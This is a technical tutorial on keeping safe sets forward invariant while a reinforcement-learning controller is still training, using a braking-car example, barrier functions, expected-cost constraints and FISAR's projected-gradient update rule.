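# Forward invariance of safe sets in learned control: guarantees for a policy that is still being trained

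## Safe sets, forward invariance and a controller that learns

A set is forward invariant in a dynamical system, which is a system that changes over time by a fixed rule, if whatever starts inside the set never leaves it. Control engineers use this property to define safety precisely. They choose a set of acceptable conditions for a machine and try to prove that the set is forward invariant. Such proofs are well understood for fixed controllers, but a controller that learns keeps changing, and any change can invalidate the proof.

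### The system moves, and so does the controller

The state s of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. The running example here is a car heading towards a wall, whose state consists of its distance x to the wall and its speed v. The controller sets the control input u, which for the car is its deceleration. Inputs have limits, and this car's brakes reach at most b = 8 m/s². The laws of motion determine how the state changes, written ṡ = f(s, u), where the dot means the rate of change over time. For the car, ẋ = −v and v̇ = −u. A negative u speeds the car up, and the car never reverses.

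A policy is the rule that turns a state into a control input. In reinforcement learning, where a computer improves a policy by trial and error, the policy is usually a neural network, and the policy parameters θ are the network's weights. (That literature calls the control input an action.) At each time step t the system yields a reward r, a number that measures how well the task is going, and training looks for parameters that make the average total reward large:

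J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ) ]

Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and E is the average over episodes, which are runs from a starting state to an end. The policy gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which J rises fastest. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) gives the usual formula, ∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(τ) · G(τ) ], where τ is an episode, G(τ) is its total discounted reward, and ∇ log π(τ) is the change of parameters that would make that episode's inputs more likely. Episodes with higher total reward therefore get more weight in the update. The formula does not contain f, so training needs sample episodes but no model of the physics. One update is θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + β∇J(θₖ), where the learning rate β sets the length of the step.

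Two processes run at once. The car's state changes many times a second, while the policy's parameters change from one batch of episodes to the next. The parameters also form a dynamical system, which evolves according to the update dynamics. The two processes are coupled because the car obeys ṡ = f(s, π(s, θₖ)) under parameters θₖ, and each update changes that equation.

### Which states count as safe

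The obvious safety rule for the car is x ≥ 0, meaning it has not hit the wall. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) call the states that obey such a rule the constraint set, and note that a state can obey the rule now and still make a violation inevitable. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Braking at 8 m/s², that car would need about 125 metres to stop. The set of states that count as safe, called the safe set, therefore has to be smaller than the constraint set, and the useful choice is one that the car can stay in.

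A set S is forward invariant if s(0) ∈ S implies s(t) ∈ S for every later t. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this is a property of the system with its controller attached and has no meaning without one. A set is controlled-invariant if, from each of its states, some available control keeps the system inside forever. Controlled invariance depends only on the physics and the input limits. Training therefore cannot change whether a set is controlled-invariant, but any update to the controller can destroy forward invariance.

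The largest controlled-invariant set within the constraint set is the best that any controller could achieve. Hobbs and colleagues call it by its traditional name, the viability kernel. When the next state is partly random, the definition has to cover every outcome. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires that, for each action the policy might take, every possible next state also be in the set.

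### Nagumo's theorem

Checking forward invariance straight from the definition would mean following every trajectory for ever. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, in Osaka, published conditions that replace this with a local check, and Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, have put the German original into English. In its modern form the theorem concerns the boundary alone: the set is forward invariant exactly when, at every boundary point, the motion does not point outward. If a function h describes the set, with h(s) ≥ 0 inside and h(s) = 0 on the boundary, the condition is

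ḣ(s) = ∇h(s) · f(s, π(s, θ)) ≥ 0 wherever h(s) = 0.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly that the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. For example, the set of real numbers y ≤ 0 can be described by h = −y³. The gradient is zero at y = 0, so ḣ = 0 there however the system moves, and a system that leaves the set at constant speed still passes the test.

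The other concerns the equation of motion. Nagumo's first theorem guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set for a while. His paper adds a condition on how fast f may change near the set to guarantee that all of them stay. Without this condition, a set can pass the check even though some solutions leave it. For ẏ = 2√|y| and the same set y ≤ 0, the velocity at the boundary is zero, but y = t² is also a solution that starts at the boundary and leaves. Modern statements usually assume that f and the policy are locally Lipschitz, meaning that nearby states have proportionately close rates of change. Standard neural networks satisfy this, but a policy that switches abruptly between two inputs does not and needs a separate argument.

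### The braking car

The set "has not hit the wall", x ≥ 0, fails this check. At its boundary, x = 0, we have ẋ = −v, so the motion points outward at any positive speed. Braking cannot prevent this, because u changes the speed and has no immediate effect on the distance. The set is therefore not forward invariant under any policy that keeps the inputs within their limits, so it is not controlled-invariant.

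A car that brakes fully from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. It can still stop if this is no more than x, that is, if

v² ≤ 2bx.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and b = 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 400/16 = 25 metres. A car 20 metres from the wall has not yet collided, but even with the brakes fully on it hits the wall at √(400 − 320), or about 9 m/s.

To test the smaller set, write h = 2bx − v². Its rate of change is

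ḣ = 2bẋ − 2vv̇ = −2bv + 2vu = 2v(u − b).

On the boundary the car needs ḣ ≥ 0, and while it is moving only full braking, u = b, achieves this. Full braking makes ḣ zero, so the car's state follows the boundary curve until the car stops at the wall. The set v² ≤ 2bx is therefore controlled-invariant, and it is forward invariant under any policy that brakes fully soon enough. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works the same example for a robot and shows that this is the largest such set. He adds that one can derive it by hand only because the state has two components. Finding the set for realistic robots takes a lot of computation, so his dissertation trains neural networks to approximate the result.

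The set is also valid only if b is correct. On a wet road with b = 4 m/s², the car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, so the set computed for 8 m/s² contains many states from which a crash is certain. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) treats braking strength as unknown within a range. The controller picks a cautious approach speed from a low estimate of that strength, and each safe stop gives it another noisy measurement. Every guarantee of forward invariance depends on some assumption of this kind about the physics, even when the learning algorithm uses no model.

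### Control barrier functions

Nagumo's condition restricts the input only on the boundary. Derajić calls enforcing it only there impractical because the system may then approach the boundary at full speed. The car could reach the boundary without braking and then need its full 8 m/s² of deceleration at once, so a delay of a tenth of a second would put it outside the set.

A control barrier function spreads the restriction over the whole set. Ames and colleagues define it as a function h for which, at every state, some available input satisfies

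∇h(s) · f(s, u) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice, and the one used from here on, is a constant rate times h, so that the condition reads ḣ ≥ −αh. On the boundary h is zero and this is Nagumo's condition again. Deeper inside, h may fall, but no faster than in proportion to what is left of it. If it falls as fast as the condition permits, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero and never crosses it. Ames and colleagues prove that any Lipschitz controller that respects the inequality makes the set forward invariant, given the non-vanishing gradient.

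For the car the condition becomes u ≥ b − αh/(2v). The table gives the least braking it requires at 20 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | α = 0.2 per second | α = 1 per second | α = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 6.0 m/s² | none | none |
| 30 m | 7.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | none |
| 25 m | 8.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |

A small α makes the car brake early, and a large α lets it brake late. If the model is exact, every positive α gives the same guarantee. But a large α leaves little margin for brake lag or sensor error, and a small α makes every approach take longer.

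Ames and colleagues show that if a function satisfies the condition in a region around the set, the system also moves back toward the set after noise pushes it out. The car in this example cannot recover this way, because once v² exceeds 2bx, h is negative and the inequality requires braking at more than 8 m/s², which the brakes cannot supply.

The inequality constrains u at the current state, regardless of how the controller chose its proposed action. It is therefore a natural basis for a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that would take the system out of a controlled-invariant set.

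### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning mostly states safety in another way. A Markov decision process describes the system in discrete time steps, by its states, actions and rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents as running alongside the reward: a cost c(s, u) for undesirable events, together with a limit d. The policy must satisfy the expected-cost constraint

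C(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, uₜ) ] − d ≤ 0.

The parameters that satisfy this condition form the safe parameter set. Sun and colleagues define safety for a policy this way, as do Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*.

With this formulation, one can estimate C from episodes, without a function h or an equation of motion. The formulation also suits tasks in which some harm is tolerable. Sun and colleagues mention a video game whose player can take a certain number of hits, with no sensible way to divide that allowance among individual moments.

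The constraint limits only an average, though. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of a process that should stay out of a high-temperature zone, and notes that the constraint does not rule out individual violations. Suppose each time step in the hot zone counts as 1, without discounting, and the limit is an average of 2 per episode. A policy that overheats for two steps in every episode meets the limit. So does one that avoids the zone for 99 episodes and then overheats for 200 steps in the next, which may destroy the reactor. Oh and colleagues object that such constraints permit rare catastrophes, and they treat zero failures as the limiting case in which the limit is set to exactly zero. Their objection seems right for crashes and explosions. It is much weaker for wear, energy use or minor discomfort, where people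 care about the average.

### One gradient step later

The car from the earlier example is now on a road where nobody drives faster than 20 m/s, and its policy has a single parameter, θ. The car coasts until the wall is θ metres away, then brakes fully. This policy is safe for every θ of at least 25. A two-line proof shows that a car that starts within the speed limit and with v² ≤ 2bx never leaves the set defined by those two conditions. The reward increases by 1 for each metre closer to the wall that the car stops.

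Suppose training has reached θ = 25.5, and a car arriving at 20 m/s stops half a metre short of the wall. The gradient of the reward points towards later braking, and with a learning rate of 1 the next update gives θ = 24.5. The same car now hits the wall at nearly 3 m/s, so the probability of a collision at that arrival speed has jumped from zero to one. None of the earlier episodes contained a collision, so there was no sign of the danger in them. The proof for θ = 25.5 is still correct, but it does not apply to the updated controller.

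Neural networks make this worse, because one weight usually affects the control input in many states at once. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, certify a given controller by computing a set that contains every state it could reach and checking that the set contains no unsafe state. They warn that retraining after a failed check changes the policy globally and may introduce new failures while removing the old one. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, observed the related problem of forgetting. In small grid worlds, policies that had learned to avoid hazards lost that ability when trained on a new task, even under methods that penalise large changes to important weights.

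People usually verify a network only after training, although they could do so after every update. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of exact verification, which is NP-complete for common networks. No known method does it efficiently in general, and even a safe controller may take too much computation to certify. Verification after training is also too late for a robot that learns on real hardware, because the intermediate policies have already controlled it. A guarantee that lasts through training has to cover the updated parameters θₖ₊₁ before anyone runs them, either through a constraint on the update or through a safety filter that works for any parameters.

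## What is kept safe: the trajectories or the policy parameters

We have to settle what a guarantee covers before asking how it can hold through every update. Researchers use "safe during training" for at least four different guarantees, three of which allow the robot to crash while it learns.

### Four guarantees

The strictest guarantee covers every trajectory, the full sequence of states in an episode. Oh and colleagues require the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be exactly zero for every policy that training produces. This guarantee holds only if all training episodes start inside the controlled-invariant set.

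A weaker guarantee allows a small failure rate. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

P( sₜ ∈ S for all t = 0, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the safe set and T is the last step of the episode. The "for all" stands inside the probability. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, note that this is stricter than asking for 1 − δ at each step separately. A policy with an independent 1% chance of being outside the set at each of 100 steps would pass the step-by-step test at δ = 0.01, yet it would leave the set in 63% of episodes. Even the joint version accepts crashes. If each update uses 100 episodes and training takes 1,000 updates, δ = 0.01 allows 1,000 crashes on average.

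The third guarantee keeps the expected-cost constraint C(θ) ≤ 0 at every update. This limits only the average cost, and *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of how widely damage can still vary between episodes. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which ends the episode. If damage is capped at 5 units in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average is limited to 5, the policy in the example goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but the second does more than 10 units of damage in about 13% of episodes.

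In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, this guarantee also holds for every training episode. What they call safety throughout learning is therefore a limit on an average.

The last guarantee covers only the finished policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records whether each algorithm guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or both. Some of the most widely used algorithms, such as constrained policy optimization, are marked as guaranteeing neither. Lagrangian methods, which add the safety cost to the objective and adjust its weight during training, can at best guarantee safety after convergence. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) explains that these methods guarantee eventual convergence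 but nothing about the intermediate policies, so reward and violations both oscillate. Unsafe intermediate policies do no harm in a simulator. They also do no harm when learning from recorded data because, as Wachi and colleagues observe, the agent never interacts with the real system.

| Guarantee | Condition | May an exploratory episode crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Every trajectory stays in the safe set | Probability 1, for all time, at every update | No |
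| Trajectories stay there with high probability | At least 1 − δ over T steps, at every update | Yes, in up to a fraction δ of episodes |
| The expected cost stays under a limit | C(θ) ≤ 0 at every update | Yes, as long as the average stays under the limit |
| The finished policy is safe | Any of the above, for the final θ only | Yes, with no limit until training ends |

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks constraints more coarsely, as hard, probabilistic or soft. Soft constraints only encourage safe behaviour, so they belong below everything in the table.

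Most of these results also include a second probability, which accounts for errors in the algorithm's estimates. An algorithm that evaluates θ from sampled episodes may accept an unsafe policy by mistake. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that with enough episodes the next policy is safe with arbitrarily high probability, but the risk of error recurs at each update. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), an error probability of ε per update leaves a confidence of 1 − Kε after K updates, which falls to zero after 1,000 updates if ε = 0.001.

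Other proofs avoid this decay. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the algorithm's confidence intervals hold together at all times, and that every state the agent visits is then safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also gives a high-probability guarantee for the whole of learning, by enforcing the constraints jointly for a finite sample of possible models of the system.

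A guarantee for each θₖ can also fail to cover some of the policies that control the machine. Some algorithms estimate a gradient by running the policy with slightly altered parameters, which may fall outside the safe parameter set even when θₖ is inside it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that the altered policies also meet the constraints, with a margin.

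### Safe parameters and unsafe states

Mestres and colleagues designed their 2025 algorithm, which builds on the robust safe gradient flow, to keep the parameters inside the safe parameter set once they are there. Forward invariance here is a property of the parameter updates. The car's motion is a different dynamical system, and the car can leave the safe set of states in individual episodes as long as the average across episodes still meets the constraint.

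A policy with safe parameters can still cause a collision. In the earlier example, the car coasts until the wall is θ metres away and then brakes at 8 m/s². Its top speed is still 20 m/s, but suppose it arrives faster than 19 m/s in only one episode in a hundred, and the constraint allows an average of 0.01 collisions per episode. Stopping from 19 m/s takes about 22.6 metres, so the safe parameter set includes every θ of at least 22.6, whereas the proof for all arrival speeds required at least 25. An update rule that never lets θ fall below 22.6 has perfect anytime safety, but at θ = 22.6 a car that arrives at 20 m/s still hits the wall at about 6 m/s.

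Safe trajectories don't imply safe parameters either. A safety filter can keep every trajectory in the safe set while training moves the policy parameters through values that would crash a car without the filter.

### From expected cost to the probability of a violation

A small enough cost limit does connect the two. Let the cost be 1 at every step on which the state is outside the safe set and 0 otherwise, and let D = Σ γᵗcₜ be the discounted count of violations in an episode. Suppose the state is outside the set at some step t no later than T. That step alone adds γᵗ to D, and γᵗ is at least γᵀ because γ is below 1. So D is at least γᵀ in every episode with a violation by step T, and at least zero in all the others. Averaging over episodes gives

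E[D] ≥ γᵀ · P(violation by step T).

If the expected discounted count of violations is at most d = γᵀδ, the probability of a violation by step T is at most δ. Paternain and colleagues proved this in 2019, along with an undiscounted version.

The budget shrinks quickly as T grows. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is about 0.0037 at T = 100 and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1,000. The derivation treats every violation as if it came at the last step, where discounting weights it least, but real violations mostly come earlier. If a policy's violations last one step and are equally likely at any point in a 1,000-step episode, the budget allows a violation in only about one in 230,000 episodes, although the designer would accept one in a hundred.

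The 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues restates the result with a limit of zero and moves the budget into the cost of each step. The printed formula appears to have a sign error, because it adds the constant γᵀδ/Σγᵗ instead of subtracting it. With the plus sign, every step has a positive cost, so the expected sum is always positive and no policy could satisfy the constraint.

The 2026 paper by Mestres and colleagues subtracts a simpler constant, δ/(T + 1), at each step. Without discounting, this bounds the violation probability by exactly δ. With discounting, the guarantee is weaker, and they prove by how much. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, their bound is 0.017 for T = 100, which seems tolerable, but for T = 1,000 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Episodes of 1,000 steps are ordinary. In their drone experiment, a policy that acts 100 times a second flies for 10 seconds. They also give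 the smaller constant that restores the bound δ, which amounts to using the budget γᵀδ derived above, and they acknowledge that their probabilistic guarantees are loose compared with the safety they see in practice.

Discounting also limits how long the guarantee lasts. Under the budget for T = 100, a policy may spend step 600 of every episode outside the safe set, because that violation adds only 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0024 to the discounted count. The guarantee for the first 100 steps still holds. Forward invariance has no time limit, and no positive budget on a discounted count can ensure it, because a late enough violation always stays within the budget.

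Without discounting, the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps stays at δ however long the episode is. Wachi and colleagues prove this by noting that the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, which is the expected count. The gap between the two now comes from long violations, because every unsafe step is counted. If a policy leaves the set in one episode out of 200 and stays out for ten steps, its violation probability is 0.005, which is below a limit of 0.01, but its expected count is 0.05, which exceeds it. The constraint on the count is therefore sufficient but not necessary for keeping the violation probability within δ. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting loss of reward by roughly λδ for long episodes, where λ measures how steeply the best achievable reward falls as the limit tightens. Ending each episode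 at its first violation would remove the gap, because the count is then 0 or 1 and its average is the violation probability.

One could also constrain the probability directly. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for its gradient, and suggest that researchers had avoided this approach because they lacked one. The 2026 theory of Mestres and colleagues also covers such constraints, but in their experiments a constraint on the all-or-nothing event tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. They instead trained with a cumulative cost, smoothed so that states deep inside the safe set cost slightly less than states near its edge.

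### An update in the middle of an episode

All of this assumes that one policy controls a whole episode. C(θ) is an average over episodes that begin in the usual starting states and run under θ to the end, so it does not apply to an episode in which one policy replaces another partway through.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, define the set that matters here. The policy-dependent feasible set of a policy π contains the states from which π obeys the safety rule for ever:

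For a policy π, let F(π) be the set of starting states from which the system obeys the rule at all times with probability 1:

F(π) = { s : P( sₜ obeys the rule for all t ≥ 0 | s₀ = s, policy π ) = 1 }.

This set depends on π, so a training update that changes the policy can also change which starting states are safe.

A state that some other policy could keep safe may still lie outside F(π). Hao and colleagues prove, for deterministic systems and policies, that F(π) is forward invariant under π. The trajectory from the next state is part of the trajectory from the present one, so if the present state has a safe future, the next state does too. But this invariance holds only under π. Another policy has its own feasible set, and the state may be outside it when that policy takes over.

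On a road with a speed limit of 12 m/s, each episode starts with the car travelling at the limit, 20 metres from the wall. A late policy coasts until the wall is 10 metres away and then brakes at 8 m/s². The car needs 9 metres to brake, so it stops 1 metre short of the wall. A gentle policy brakes at 4 m/s² whenever the car is moving, so the car needs 18 metres and stops 2 metres short. Both policies are safe from this starting state, with an expected cost of zero.

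Suppose training replaces the late policy with the gentle one when the car reaches x = 10 m, still at v = 12 m/s. The late policy would have stopped the car in time by braking at 8 m/s², since v² = 144 is below 2 · 8 · 10 = 160. The gentle policy brakes at only 4 m/s², and 144 exceeds 2 · 4 · 10 = 80, so the car hits the wall at 8 m/s. Both policies have parameters in the safe parameter set, and the crash is due entirely to the timing of the update.

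When a machine receives policy parameters from a separate computer, new parameters can arrive while it is moving unless the software holds them back. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), for example, a small on-board computer balances a pole on a moving cart while a remote workstation periodically sends it new parameters.

### When a change of policy is safe

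The simplest remedy is to update the policy only between episodes and to start each episode inside the new policy's feasible set. Much of the theory assumes something close to this. Wendl and colleagues, for example, reset their agent after each episode before they deploy the next policy. This remedy doesn't work for a chemical plant that runs for months, because the plant has no such pauses.

A new policy can safely take over mid-episode if the current state lies in its feasible set. For the car at 12 m/s, the gentle policy can take over if 144 ≤ 8x, so the car must be at least 18 metres from the wall, which holds only for the first 2 metres of the episode. After that the software should wait until the car has stopped. Wendl and colleagues run a comparable check on cost at every step to decide when a cautious fallback policy must take over from the one in training. They add the cost so far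 to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback acts instead.

Switching policies at any moment is safe if one set is forward invariant under all the policies in use, because the state is inside the set when the new policy takes over and the new policy keeps it there. For the car, v² ≤ 8x is such a set for every policy that brakes at 4 m/s² or more on the set's boundary. The late policy coasts out of this set 18 metres from the wall, so requiring the common set excludes it, even though it never crashes when used for a whole episode. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) applies the idea to a hovering quadcopter, using a finite list of actions that all keep the same set of states invariant, so training can freely change how the policy selects among these actions.

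This problem also arises in switched systems, whose laws of motion jump between several modes. In *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions*, Anand, Jungers and colleagues (2025) warn that using a single barrier function for all modes is restrictive, and that one may not be found even for a safe system. The alternative is to use a separate barrier function for each mode and impose a condition on every switch. In their convention, positive values mark unsafe states, and the value must not rise when switching from one function to the next. A graph records which sequences of modes the conditions cover. They prove that if the graph leaves out even one possible sequence, some unsafe system will satisfy all the conditions. This is awkward for learning, because each update creates a new mode and nobody can list the modes in advance.

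Yang and colleagues need no such list, because each update in their method can only enlarge the policy's feasible set. The update raises the reward inside the current feasible set and lowers a measure of future violations outside it. Every state that was safe under the old policy stays safe under the new one, so the policy can be updated at any time. They prove this for deterministic systems with finitely many states. In experiments, they report no violations on low-dimensional tasks and some on high-dimensional ones, though fewer than other methods.

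On the 12 m/s road, their rule would allow a change from the gentle policy to the late one, but not back. It would still allow some gentle braking. A policy that brakes at 4 m/s² while v² ≤ 8x, and at 8 m/s² otherwise, has the same feasible set as the late policy, so training could switch to it even with the car at full speed 10 metres from the wall.

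## A linear constraint on each policy update

Sun and colleagues' FISAR (Forward Invariant Safe Reinforcement Learning) applies the inequality that defines a control barrier function to the policy parameters θ instead of the state of the car. This requires no model of the physics, because whoever trains the controller chooses how θ changes. In the ideal case of exact gradients and very small steps, training that obeys the inequality keeps θ inside the safe parameter set.

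### The barrier condition applied to training

FISAR treats training as continuous motion, in which the parameters have a velocity θ̇. By the chain rule, the expected-cost constraint C changes at the rate ∇C(θ) · θ̇. Throughout training, Sun and colleagues require

∇C(θ) · θ̇ ≤ −α(C(θ)),

where α is a function of the same kind as in the car's inequality, in the simplest case a constant rate times C. This is the linearised update constraint. Setting h = −C turns it into ḣ ≥ −αh, the inequality that governed the car's approach to the wall. The cost may therefore rise quickly only while it is far below its limit.

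The car could satisfy its inequality only if its brakes were strong enough, but training sets θ̇ directly rather than through an equation of motion. Imposing the inequality requires only the value and gradient of C. The value is an average over sampled episodes, and the gradient comes from the policy-gradient formula with costs in place of rewards, so both contain sampling error.

The inequality is linear in θ̇, although C is usually a very complicated function of θ. At any given θ, C(θ) and ∇C(θ) are fixed, so the permitted velocities fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The safe parameter set may be curved or disconnected, but nobody has to describe its shape. Sun and colleagues contrast this with putting a neural-network policy into the control barrier function's inequality for the car. That would give a nonlinear condition on θ for every state, because the control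 input depends on θ through the network.

The FISAR paper also argues for judging whole episodes, because a controller that corrects one input at a time can be short-sighted and may have to solve an optimisation problem at every time step. FISAR does the extra computation during training, and the finished policy runs on its own.

### Staying inside and getting back

On the boundary of the safe parameter set, C(θ) = 0, so the inequality becomes ∇C · θ̇ ≤ 0. The parameters therefore never move outward across the boundary, and the set is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem. With several constraints, each constraint's safe set is forward invariant, so their intersection is too.

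The proof in the FISAR paper omits some of the conditions that the theorem needs. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022) gives them for a closely related method. If there is one constraint, the gradient of C must not vanish on the boundary, and if there are several, there must be a direction that lowers every constraint that is at its limit. The gradients of the constraints and of the reward must also be locally Lipschitz.

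The condition on the gradient matters in practice. Sun and colleagues note that a rule for every time step can be rewritten as an expected-cost constraint by counting the violations in an episode and setting the limit to zero. But an expected count is never negative, so every safe θ is a minimum of C, where ∇C = 0. The inequality then becomes 0 ≤ 0 and permits every update, including one that leads directly out of the set. FISAR needs a limit above zero to have any effect before the first violation, so it must allow some violations on average.

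If training starts with an unsafe policy, the same inequality forces the cost down. With a constant rate α, it requires Ċ ≤ −αC. The product C·e^(αt) changes at the rate e^(αt)(Ċ + αC), which is never positive, and therefore

C(θ(t)) ≤ C(θ(0)) · e^(−αt).

The violation shrinks at least exponentially. If training starts at a safe point, the right-hand side of the bound is never above zero, so the bound gives a second proof of invariance. This proof does not use Nagumo's theorem, but it assumes that training satisfies the inequality at every point it reaches.

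In practice, training updates the parameters in discrete steps, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + βθ̇ₖ. Ignoring the error from the finite step size, each update multiplies a violation by at most 1 − αβ. Sun and colleagues set α = 20 and β = 0.001 in their navigation experiment, so a violation shrinks by at least 2% per update. At that rate, it halves in about 34 updates, and about 9% remains after 120.

The bound never reaches zero, but Allibhoy and Cortés point out that training enters the set in finite time if the optimal parameters lie in its interior. When safety and reward conflict, though, the best policy usually uses its whole cost budget and lies on the boundary. Training that starts outside the set may then stay slightly over the limit however long it runs, so anytime safety requires a safe starting policy.

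### Projecting the gradient

Near the boundary, the policy gradient often breaks the inequality, because the changes that raise the reward also raise the cost. The simplest remedy is to use the permitted velocity closest to ∇J. With g = ∇C(θ), this is

θ̇ = ∇J − max(0, (g · ∇J + αC)/‖g‖²) g.

If ∇J already satisfies the inequality, the maximum is zero and training follows the gradient. Otherwise, the formula subtracts just enough of g to make g · θ̇ equal to −αC.

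For a policy with two parameters and C = ‖θ‖² − 1, the safe parameter set is a disc of radius 1. At θ = (0.9, 0), C = −0.19 and g = (1.8, 0). With ∇J = (1, 1) and α = 1, following the gradient would raise C at a rate of 1.8, but the inequality permits only 0.19. The formula therefore subtracts 1.61/3.24 ≈ 0.497 times g from ∇J, which gives θ̇ ≈ (0.106, 1). This correction slows motion towards the edge to about a tenth of its original speed and leaves motion along the edge unchanged.

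| θ | C | Largest permitted θ̇₁ | Projected gradient θ̇ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | 0.75 | (0.75, 1) |
| (0.9, 0) | −0.19 | 0.106 | (0.106, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.44 | −0.183 | (−0.183, 1) |

If ∇J stays at (1, 1) everywhere, the parameters end up at about (0.71, 0.71), the point of the disc where θ₁ + θ₂ is largest. ∇J and g point the same way there, so the formula gives zero. The point is a KKT point, meaning it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that, inside the set, the projected gradient is zero exactly at the KKT points.

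α determines how early the constraint takes effect. At (0.9, 0), α = 5 permits θ̇₁ up to 0.53, and α = 10 does not restrict this gradient. As α goes to infinity, the constraint acts only on the boundary, where the direction of motion changes abruptly. Uchibe and Doya's policy-gradient method (2007) also projected the gradient only when a constraint was active. Achiam, Held and colleagues objected in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that this could not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place.

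The factor in front of g plays the same role as the weight on the safety cost in a Lagrangian method. A Lagrangian method adjusts its weight gradually, so the weight tends to be too small when a violation begins and too large after it ends. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes the oscillation of such methods to this lag. The projection has no lag because it computes the factor from the current C and g at each update.

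### Several constraints at once

A robot among several obstacles may have a separate cost limit for each. Each constraint Cᵢ adds a linear inequality, and the permitted velocities form a polytope, the region where all the half-spaces overlap. With more than one constraint, the closest point in the polytope generally has no simple formula, because correcting one inequality can break another. The usual approach is to run an iterative solver at each update.

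Sun and colleagues avoid the solver by changing what "closest" means. Write the inequalities as Aθ̇ ≤ b, where each row of A is a gradient ∇Cᵢ and each entry of b is −αCᵢ. Let x₀ be the velocity to correct. Instead of the ordinary distance they minimise (θ̇ − x₀)ᵀQ(θ̇ − x₀), with a matrix Q chosen so that AQ⁻¹Aᵀ is the identity. Under this metric the constraints no longer interact, and the multiplier for each one is simply the amount by which x₀ breaks it:

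λ = max(0, Ax₀ − b), θ̇ = x₀ − Q⁻¹Aᵀλ.

Many matrices meet the condition, and they pick the one whose inverse is closest to a multiple of the identity. The size of that multiple turns out not to matter. It cancels in the product Q⁻¹Aᵀ, which leaves

θ̇ = x₀ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ max(0, Ax₀ − b).

Multiplying by A gives Aθ̇ = min(Ax₀, b), taken row by row. Each constraint that x₀ violates therefore holds with equality, and the others keep the rate of change they had under x₀. With a single constraint, the formula is the same as the Euclidean one above.

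The matrix AAᵀ has an inverse only if the gradients are linearly independent. Sun and colleagues assume this and conclude that a permitted update always exists if there are no more constraints than parameters. That conclusion is too optimistic, because the gradients can be linearly dependent even then. Min and Azizan (2024) make the same assumption in *HardNet* for a similar formula, which they build into the last layer of a neural network so that its outputs always satisfy several linear constraints.

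Holding the satisfied constraints at their old rates is unnecessary and can lower the reward. Suppose θ lies on the boundary of two constraints, C₁ and C₂, whose gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), and ∇J = (1, 1). Following ∇J would raise C₁ at a rate of 1, which breaks the first inequality, and lower C₂ at a rate of 1. The formula stops C₁ from rising and keeps C₂ falling at the same rate. The only velocity that does both is (0, −1), which lowers the reward at a rate of 1. The Euclidean projection gives (0, 0), which satisfies both inequalities and is the right answer because no permitted velocity raises the reward here.

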